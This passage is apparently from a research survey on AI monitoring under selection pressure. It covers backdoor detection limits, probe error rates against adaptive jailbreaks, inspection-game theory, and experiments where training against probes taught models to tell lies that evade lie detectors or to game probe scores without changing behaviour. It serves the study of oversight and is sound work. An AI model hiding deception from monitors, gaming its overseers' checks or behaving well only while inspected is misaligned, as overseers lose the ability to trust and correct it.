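4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender can fully inspect the function it receives, f or f*, but can't compare it with the other. The trigger x* has to be random because an attacker who saw x* before choosing f could give f odd behaviour at x* and leave that behaviour out of f*. The defender then couldn't tell whether the attacker had inserted odd behaviour or removed it.

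With unlimited computing power, how reliably a defender can recognise a backdoor depends on how flexible the functions are. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can give every possible combination of yes and no. The defender's chance of failure is roughly the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to a constant factor. It never needs to exceed 50%, because the defender can always guess at random. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million leaves a failure rate on the order of 0.1%, while one that affects an input in a thousand may be impossible to recognise reliably.

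To check an input, the defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, then learns from that sample to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with many new samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

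Christiano and colleagues prove that if a backdoored function may be any circuit of reasonable size, no defender with a feasible amount of computing time can recognise the backdoor's trigger noticeably better than by guessing. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble any circuit so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly distinguish it from a scrambled version of another circuit with the same behaviour. A defender may therefore inspect the entire network and still be unable to recognise the trigger.

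For decision trees, by contrast, there is a defence that works and takes very little computation. A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, at a point called a leaf. The defender counts the questions and raises an alarm if there are too many. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives only about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always needs such a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes 20 or more questions deep less than 0.1% of the time, so false alarms are rare.

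Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. It is an internal monitor backed by a proof, and it works because the rarity of the backdoor forces the computation to leave a trace. That kind of link would let an indicator survive selection, but it is fragile because whether the trace exists depends on how the function is written. The paper also gives a logical formula with a backdoor in which no single step ever receives an unusual combination of inputs, although a plainer formula with exactly the same behaviour contains a step that reveals the trigger.

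### Altered inputs and altered networks

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of an AI system that cooperates in training and misbehaves elsewhere, and they note the limits of this comparison. In their game, the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger, but a trained model's triggers would arise from its design and data rather than at random. Relearning is also a doubtful defence when a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

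Other differences favour the developer. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though it may well produce a network that is hard to understand for simpler reasons. Developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew one secret number the attacker used during construction could easily find the trigger.

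Most theory on adversarial examples assumes a fixed classifier and an opponent who deliberately alters the input within some limit ε. Training on a monitor's score changes the network instead, so the same input produces different activations. No ε limits how far those activations can move, and the main constraint is that the network must still perform its task. The danger is therefore greater in this respect than the theorems imply. It is smaller in another respect, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss from the network's current state rather than searching for the worst case, and the first improvement it finds may be a real change in behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how often training produces evasion, since the theorems can show only that nothing guarantees a monitor's accuracy under selection.

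### The probes built for Gemini

The theory fits more closely when the model is finished and its users choose the prompts, as with the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues built. They tested the probes on data unlike the training data, including very long prompts, conversations that become malicious only after several turns, and attacks written to avoid detection. The table gives the share of attacks missed by a simple linear probe, by the more elaborate probe the researchers selected for further work, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model reading the text.

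| Attacks missed | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Previously known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Adaptive tests | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.)

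The overall error of 2.6% is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. This weighting is sensible for a service where attacks are very rare, but it means a probe can miss more than two-fifths of the attacks in one category and still have a low overall error.

The linear probe failed on long prompts even without an attacker, because averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. The selected probe, by contrast, missed only 2.4% of the jailbreaks already in circulation but 42.5% of the attacks in the adaptive tests. The detectors that Tramèr examined similarly did well on fixed attacks and poorly on new ones. The final version of the adaptive tests did not tailor its attacks to any particular probe, so even 42.5% is not a worst-case figure.

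Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth of the adaptive attacks, so the problem isn't confined to monitors that read activations. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by sending Gemini only the 8% or so of requests on which the probe's score was least certain, although the error bars are wide. This helps with borderline cases but would do little against an attack that gets a confidently low score from the probe, because Gemini would never receive it.

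A developer cannot choose a probe based on adaptive test results alone. One design missed only 3.9% of the adaptive attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

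## What can an inspector learn from an agent that responds to inspection?

Someone who rewords a blocked request until it gets through is responding to the monitor, and so is a training process whose loss includes the monitor's score. Standard statistical tests don't account for such a response. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) gives the example of an official who checks a factory for illegal pollution. Like a doctor using a diagnostic test, the official can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. But unlike having a disease, polluting is a choice, and the factory manager's choice may depend on how the official inspects.

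Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

### Solving the game

An agent chooses whether to comply or violate. At the same time, an inspector decides whether to inspect, without seeing the agent's choice. An inspection detects a violation with probability d, and we assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

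| What happens | Agent | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies, no inspection | 0 | 0 |
| Agent complies, inspection | 0 | −1 |
| Agent violates, no inspection | 1 | −10 |
| Agent violates, inspection detects it | −4 | −1 |
| Agent violates, inspection misses it | 1 | −11 |

If d is high, neither side can settle on one choice. An agent who expects an inspection complies, an inspector who expects compliance saves the cost of inspecting, and an agent who expects no inspection violates. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both therefore choose at random. Let p be the inspection rate and v the violation rate. A violation earns the agent, on average,

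(1 − pd) − 4pd = 1 − 5pd

Complying gives the agent a payoff of 0, so the agent is indifferent between complying and not complying only if p = 1/(5d). An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and prevents an expected loss of 10vd, so the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only if v = 1/(10d).

| Detection rate | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspections that find a violation | Chance of a violation after a clean inspection |
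|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 33% |

A worse instrument leads to more inspections and more violations, but the share of inspections that find something stays at 10%. This share is vd, and the inspector's costs fix it at 1/10. An inspector who judges the instrument by how often it finds something could therefore mistake a bad one for a good one. (Both sides must know d for this to hold. If the inspector believes that d is 1 when it is really 0.5, and so inspects only 20% of the time, the agent always violates and half of the inspections find a violation.)

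Below d = 0.2, violating pays even if the inspector inspects every time, because 1 − 5d is then positive. Inspecting is still worth its cost down to d = 0.1, but it only catches some violations and deters none. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the general condition for deterrence when the inspector always inspects:

d > gain / (gain + penalty)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the detection probability d must exceed 1/5 to deter violations. When a system is trained against the monitor, d can fall below this threshold during training, so a monitor that once deterred violations may no longer deter them.

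### Why a larger penalty does not reduce violations

Suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 9. Violating now earns 1 − 10pd, so the inspection rate halves to 1/(10d), or 10% for a perfect instrument. The violation rate remains 10%. The larger penalty deters violations at first, but the inspector then has less reason to inspect and cuts back until violating is worthwhile again. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, because it must be just high enough to make inspecting worthwhile. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) note in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that this result is awkward for any policy of deterrence.

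Raising the penalty to 9 does, however, lower the minimum detection rate from 0.2 to 0.1. The penalty also matters if the inspector keeps the fine, because the fine is then part of the inspector's payoff. In Avenhaus's analysis of ticket checks on Munich public transport, the equilibrium share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves this share. In this equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that this is partly because regular fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before a check begins.

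Reducing the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.1 lowers the violation rate with a perfect instrument from 10% to 1%. Probes have this advantage because they take little compute to run, although somebody still has to investigate what they flag.

### Committing in advance

The inspector does much better by announcing a binding inspection rate. If the rate is just above 1/(5d), violating earns the agent slightly less than complying, so the agent always complies and the inspector's only loss comes from inspecting. With a perfect instrument, that loss is about 0.2 per case, compared with an expected loss of 1 in the original game.

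von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a similar result for games that last many periods, in which the inspector has only a few inspections and the agent can count them. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, detection is certain, and the agent wants to violate once, for the same gain and penalty as before. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, an immediate violation earns 1 − 5p. Waiting earns p, because the agent can violate safely in the second period if the inspection is already over. The two are equal at p = 1/6. With commitment, the inspector uses the same probability, and the agent complies for as long as an inspection remains and violates once it is gone. A developer who monitors a model only before release is in much the same position as an inspector with no inspections left, if the model can recognize that testing has ended.

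Commitment is hard to sustain because an inspector who deters every violation must keep paying for inspections that find none. False alarms make this worse. Avenhaus shows that if an inspection can raise a false alarm, full compliance cannot be an equilibrium without commitment, since an inspector who expects compliance would stop inspecting. The inspector can solve this by committing to a false alarm rate, which for a probe means fixing the threshold and continuing to use it.

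False alarms also make complying less attractive. If a false alarm costs a complying agent 1 and occurs with probability α, deterrence requires

d > (1 + α) / 5

so a false alarm rate of 10% raises the minimum detection rate from 20% to 22%.

### Signals that are costly and signals that cannot be faked

In the inspection game, the agent chooses only whether to violate. An agent may also be able to influence what the inspector sees. Economists and biologists have studied when an observer can still trust a signal.

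Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant is. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else. Each year of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive worker 1. Reaching y raises anyone's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for productive workers if y is below 2 and for the others if y is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 years therefore separates the two groups, even if education teaches nothing useful. A requirement can separate them only because education costs the less productive workers more.

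The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper distinguished costly signals from indices, which an animal cannot fake because they depend physically on the quality they reveal. For example, a tiger marks trees by scratching as high as it can reach, so a small tiger cannot leave a large tiger's mark. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), gives an example from spam that comes close to an index. A spammer can easily add innocent words to a message, but removing the link to malicious software would defeat the message's purpose.

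A network in training gives up some task performance to produce a clean reading on a probe. Suppose that a harmful shortcut earns 3 units of reward, that keeping it but hiding it from the probe would lose 1 unit, and that training fully optimizes reward minus a penalty on the probe's reading. Any penalty above 1 then leads to hiding. Raising the penalty to 10 doesn't help, because hiding still loses 1 unit and dropping the shortcut still loses 3. If hiding lost 5 units instead, a penalty above 3 would remove the shortcut. Training changes the network only when the penalty exceeds the smaller of the two losses, and it then makes the change with the smaller loss.

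A reading resists selection best when the behaviour needs the computation being read, just as the malaria test for pLDH detects an enzyme the parasite needs. For example, a model that lies only when nobody is checking must carry some information about whether anybody is checking, since otherwise it would give the same answers in both situations. But this shows only that the information exists somewhere in the activations, and training can move it to a direction that a given probe does not read.

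### Designing a classifier for people who respond to it

Hardt and colleagues study a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees the classifier and may then change an input at a known cost. In their opening example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, a number that predicts success at school. Parents who learn the rule can fill the attic with unread books.

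In the game, the Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so the Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose each book costs 0.04, so parents will buy fewer than 50, and the school wants to admit the homes that had more than 100 books before anyone heard of the rule. If the school requires 150 books, every home that started with more than 100 will meet the requirement and no other home will, so the school makes no mistakes even though everyone can game the rule.

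The solution works because the cost of books limits how many a family can add. Without a similar limit on how far activations can move, a stricter probe threshold would do little good, because the activations of harmful cases could move past any threshold. The school must also know the cost, and the method burdens honest applicants, since a family with 120 books has to buy 30 more.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs that depend only on the difference between a value assigned to the starting point and one assigned to the end point, as with books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and an inaccurate estimate of the costs. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of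 Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, efficient methods cannot always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve.

### Improvement, gaming and causes

An agent can respond to a classifier by gaming it or by actually improving. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a company that hires engineers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule improves the applicants. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the rule leads applicants to contribute more without becoming more skilled. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

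Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier causes as

average true quality after people respond − average true quality before

and call the response gaming if this is not positive. They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that cause improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose A and B are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. Ask the designer for a rule that raises B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists, provided that some change in A raises B on average. If B causes A, no such rule exists. Repeating this for every link reveals all the causal directions, which observational data alone generally cannot do. A reliable designer must therefore have causal knowledge, whether or not anyone calls it that.

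Miller and colleagues show that a monitor need not read a cause of the harmful behaviour. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet rewarding marks leads students to learn if studying is easier than cheating. Likewise, training against an effect of deception could make a model more honest if dropping the deception is easier than erasing that effect.

Auditing can change which response costs an agent less. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who falls just short of approval. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if the lender detects the lie. If the lender detects 5% of lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. Once the lender detects more than 20% of lies, lying costs more than the credential, so the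 applicant earns the credential instead. At 40%, for example, lying costs 1.0 on average.

For a network, an audit would be an independent check of behaviour that penalizes harmful cases with clean probe readings. In the example of the harmful shortcut, hiding it adds 1 to the loss and dropping it adds 3. With a penalty of 10, an audit that caught more than 20% of hidden cases would make hiding the shortcut add more to the loss, on average, than dropping it. The probe's own penalty can't do this because it doesn't apply to cases that are successfully hidden.

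Steering experiments like Xun's test only the network's present weights, so it is hard to know in advance which response training will most easily produce. The direct way to find out is to train against the probe and measure the behaviour separately.

### When repeated refitting settles down

A developer might respond to evasion by refitting the probe, training against the new one, and repeating the process. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop in general. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory requires no assumptions about the goals of those being predicted or how hard it is for them to adapt, only a rule for what data each predictor will produce.

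Suppose one number θ, such as a threshold, describes the probe. On a network that does not respond to the probe, the best value is 1. Each unit of θ in the present probe makes the network respond in a way that shifts the next best value by k. Refitting then follows

θ′ = 1 + kθ

The last column of the table shows a variant where, from the second round on, the developer refits on equal amounts of data from the two most recent probes.

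| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = −1.2 | k = −1.2, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 | 0.51 |

For k = 0.5, the probe settles at 2, because each refit halves its distance from that value. For k = 1.2, it diverges, because each refit moves it further from the stable value, −5. In general, the stable value is 1/(1 − k), and each refit multiplies the probe's distance from it by k, so refitting converges from any starting point only if k lies between −1 and 1.

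Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of this for predictors with many parameters. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β how quickly its gradient changes with the data and the parameters. Refitting converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ / β

because each refit multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. The condition is tight, in that refitting can fail to converge if any part of it is missing. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions suited to neural networks and a case in which refitting alternates between two values forever.

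Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that keeping old data can help. In the table, mixing in the previous round's data makes the process converge to 0.45 at k = −1.2, where it otherwise swings more widely each round. The same mixture does not stop the divergence at k = 1.2, where each refit moves further in the same direction instead of overshooting.

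A stable probe is not necessarily a good one, because stability means only that no other probe does better on the data that the current probe produces. If the network's response makes harmful and harmless cases look the same to every probe of that type, refitting may settle on a probe that is useless to the developer. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable predictor can also differ from the predictor that has the lowest loss once the response is taken into account, although the two are close when the response is weak. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions affect the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a bank's predictions of default may be accurate because the bank causes the defaults.

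### Is a network a player?

Inspection games assume an agent that prefers some outcomes to others and acts on those preferences. Gradient descent has no preferences or intentions, so readers may reasonably ask what justifies calling a network a player.

One answer is that the mathematics often does not need intentions. Ishikawa and Fontanari replace the two rational players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. For the payoffs used here and d = 1, the violation rate v and the inspection rate p then change, apart from constant factors for speed, according to

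dv/dt = v(1 − v)(1 − 5p) and dp/dt = p(1 − p)(10v − 1)

Violations spread when inspections are below 20%, and inspections spread when violations are above 10%. These thresholds are the equilibrium rates of the original game, although nobody in the population calculates them. Natural selection similarly produces animal signals that fit game theory, although the animals don't understand it.

A calculation in *Performative Prediction* supports the same conclusion. In a simulation of credit scoring, each applicant chooses the best change to features x, given a linear score with weights θ and a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best choice is

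x′ = x − εθ

where a larger ε means that changes are cheaper. A gradient step on a linear probe's score, taken directly on the activations, has exactly this form, with w in place of θ. An observer who saw only the movement could not tell whether a calculating applicant or a gradient had produced it.

The case against begins with foresight. Commitment helps the inspector because the agent anticipates inspections and complies before any take place. Gradient descent responds only to penalties that enter an update, so a policy of inspecting 20% of cases has no effect on the weights until some inspection catches a violation. If violations are too rare to appear in training, the announced penalty has no influence at all. (A language model might still respond to a description of the policy in its prompt, but that would be a separate ability.)

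A process without foresight need not reach the equilibrium either. In the equations above, the two rates circle around 10% and 20% without settling. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that in finite populations, chance eventually pushes the system to an extreme, such as no crime at all. High penalties make the no-crime outcome more likely, contrary to the classical result. Penalties only slightly above the gain also make it more likely, and moderate penalties are the least effective. A training run also follows a single path to one outcome, so the equilibrium rates are a poor forecast of its result.

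It can also be unclear who the player is. A network with fixed weights can adjust to a change in the inspection rate only if information about the change reaches it. During training, the optimizer changes the weights, and the payoff is whatever the developers put into the loss or reward. When a user searches for a prompt that gets past inspection, the user is fully a player and the network is only part of the environment.

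Treating a responsive system as passive is probably more dangerous than assuming it is a clever opponent, because it leads a developer to trust old error rates. Ishikawa and Fontanari note that the political scientist George Tsebelis called the first mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man who at first has only nature to deal with. But a developer who assumes a clever opponent may reject a useful monitor because of a strategy that training would never find. Performative prediction requires neither assumption, because it depends only on how the data change when the monitor changes, which a developer can measure by experiment.

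## Do models trained on a probe's score change their behaviour or only the score?

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford University, used one probe first to choose among finished answers and then to supply the reward for training. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and the task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A short program can check any answer, so the researchers always knew whether a high probe score went with a correct answer.

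They first trained the model on the checker's verdicts, which raised its accuracy on a small test set from 29% to 54%. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the point where the model stops reasoning and starts its answer. On 406 new problems, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The probe was useful for choosing which answers to keep. With one answer per problem, the model got 54.9% right. When it wrote 16 answers per problem and the researchers kept the one with the highest probe score, it got 67.0% right. If it answered only when the probe score was high, which was on about half the problems, 98% of its answers were correct.

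Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward and trained for 100 steps. They did this twice, starting once from the model already trained on the checker's verdicts and once from the version before that training. In the table, the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right form.

| Step | Trained start: probe | Trained start: checker | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: checker |
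|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Both runs ended with nearly perfect probe scores and much worse arithmetic. Training on the score changed the model, even though the pressure was only indirect, whereas choosing among 16 answers only filters them. The probe had partly learned features that only correlate with correct answers, and training broke that correlation. Such a high score could not have come from real skill, because training on the checker had left the model solving fewer than 60% of the problems.

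Two milder designs kept the checker in the reward. In one, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's, so the reward for a wrong answer could never exceed 0.1. In the other, the probe's score only determined which four of eight answers the model learned from. Accuracy was 61.1% and 59.8% respectively, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, and neither gain is statistically convincing. Both designs also need a reliable checker, which makes the probe largely unnecessary.

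The project also ran a steering test like Xun's before and after training on the probe's score. Before training, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After training, it beat the random direction by 8 points at one of three strengths. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimization had made the direction partly causal, but with only about 100 problems per test, that gap could easily be chance. They ran the reward experiments only on their smallest model.

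### Lies that pay when they pass

Developers rarely have a program that can check honesty. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when they use a probe instead. Its dataset has 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumours of a problem. According to the background information, a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

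The scheme assumes that cheap raters prefer a lie they don't recognize, while expensive raters always prefer the truth. A linear probe fitted on 5% of the data checks each answer, and any answer it flags goes to an expensive rater. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches. The probe affected only these labels, and it read the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than the model in training.

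Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies and the model cannot influence which ones. A lie then earns, on average,

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more only if t is below one third. This threshold is the deterrence condition from the inspection game, gain / (gain + penalty), with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2 relative to telling the truth.

In practice, a third was not nearly enough. Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers of its own to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores each one. The table gives results on 100 test questions.

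| Training method | Lies the probe catches in the dataset | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The break-even calculation goes wrong because t is the probe's average detection rate on the lies in the dataset, whereas the model's reward depends on the lies it tells. If the probe catches 80% of the dataset's lies, a random one earns an average of 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. But if training moves the model towards lies that the probe catches only 20% of the time, each earns an average of 1.4, more than the 1 for telling the truth. Honesty earns more than lying only if the probe catches more than a third of the model's own lies, and measurements made before training don't guarantee that.

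Exploration helps training find these lies. If eight lies each had an independent 57% chance of being caught, there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed, and GRPO would reinforce it over the others. At a detection rate of 95%, that chance falls to 34%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. DPO compares one fixed pair per question, which makes it much harder to learn which lies pass. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as detection got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. With GRPO, it jumped to over 85% once detection fell below roughly 75%.

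However, the original model already lied in 22% of its answers. DPO with a good probe lowered this rate somewhat, but a rate just under 25% shows only that training did no harm.

A high detection rate also leaves the reward model with fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies used for training, about 25,000 pass a probe that catches 57%, but only about 2,900 pass one that catches 95%. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more direct information about which lies had passed, honesty required a higher detection rate. Some of the honesty in these experiments may therefore depend on the reward model's limited ability to identify lies that pass, a limitation that better reward models would remove. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the honesty, because lying rose much faster than the reward model's ability did. They also found that the probe improves with model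 size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. In full training runs on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, size made no clear difference.

The third influence was how close the model stayed to the original. GRPO penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, in this case a version of the original with some initial fine-tuning. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference for DPO. Such a penalty can only help if the reference model is fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave also note that training for recent reasoning models uses ever weaker penalties of this kind.

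Developers might use such a scheme anyway because it saves money. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. On Cundy and Gleave's figures, a probe that catches 80% of them would require about 18,000 expert labels in total. Using the same number of labels on randomly chosen answers would check 15% of the answers and so catch about 15% of the lies, well short of the break-even third. But random checks have one advantage over the probe, which is that they are equally likely to catch any lie.

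Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers. The probe caught about 70% of lies while flagging 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 90% while flagging 1%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10%. In a cheaper variant without expert review, every flag counted as a lie. Results were similar up to a detection rate of 90%, but above that lying seemed to increase again, perhaps because the many false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the probe. The results for this variant come from a few preliminary runs. The study uses one dataset and simulated raters, and counts only direct contradictions of the background as lies.

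### Refitting the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a probe as the only source of training towards good behaviour. For harmfulness, it trained two models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B model with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which its developers had never trained to refuse. For honesty, it trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. At each step, the model wrote answers, and the loss pushed every token's score towards the good side of the probe's boundary. A second loss term kept the model's responses to ordinary instructions close to the original ones.

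In some runs, the probe kept its initial weights throughout. In others, the researchers refitted it after every update, using the same labelled texts.

Models trained against a frozen probe changed only the score. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness, which an automated grader rated from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Training against refitted probes reduced harmfulness substantially and kept scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions close to the original.

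Refitting the probe probably works because it removes the benefit of merely shifting the activations. A shift that improves the score on the current probe does little to improve it on the next one, which the researchers fit to the shifted activations. Harmless text should score well on any probe that separates harmful from harmless text, so a model that changes its behaviour should still score well after each refit. By the end of training, some refitted probes pointed at nearly a right angle to the original, so the activations had changed a great deal.

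Honesty also improved on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training, 0.63 after training against one refitted linear probe, and 0.75 after training against a set of several. These figures are probably somewhat too high, a small-scale case of regressional Goodhart, because the researchers chose the best point in each run using the same 100 questions.

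They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives the new probes' AUROC on held-out labelled texts.

| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After one refitted linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After 16 refitted non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

A fresh probe could therefore still read the property. But it could do so just as well after training against a frozen linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, although those models had remained harmful. The fact that a new probe works is therefore no evidence that behaviour has improved. The texts in this test also came from existing datasets rather than from the trained models, so the test does not measure how well a probe would catch a trained model's own bad answers. (Where the information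 goes inside the network is a separate question.)

At the selected points in training, the less harmful models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they treated the request as a harmless one or produced broken text, especially in Mistral's case. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss penalizes activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The honesty results look better in this respect, because the answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise.

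### Reading a frozen copy of the model

A developer can also rule out shifts in the activations by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes the text, and the frozen copy processes it to supply the activations. The score then depends only on the text, so the ∇s term disappears from Fel and colleagues' formula for the gradient of the expected penalty.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this design to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and trained Google's Gemma-3-12B in four steps:

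1. Two probes locate factual claims in the model's answer and flag those that are probably false.
2. The model sees each flagged claim again and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. One of two further probes scores the reply, depending on whether it is a retraction or a correction. These probes imitate verdicts that a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached with the help of web search.
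4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward also includes the original Gemma's judgement of whether the reply is readable and on topic.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from resolving flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from using probes on finished or half-finished text, as the Stanford selector did, rather than from training on their scores.

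Still, the part due to training seems to be a real change in behaviour. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini chose its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Selecting replies with the reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues tested this on only one run.

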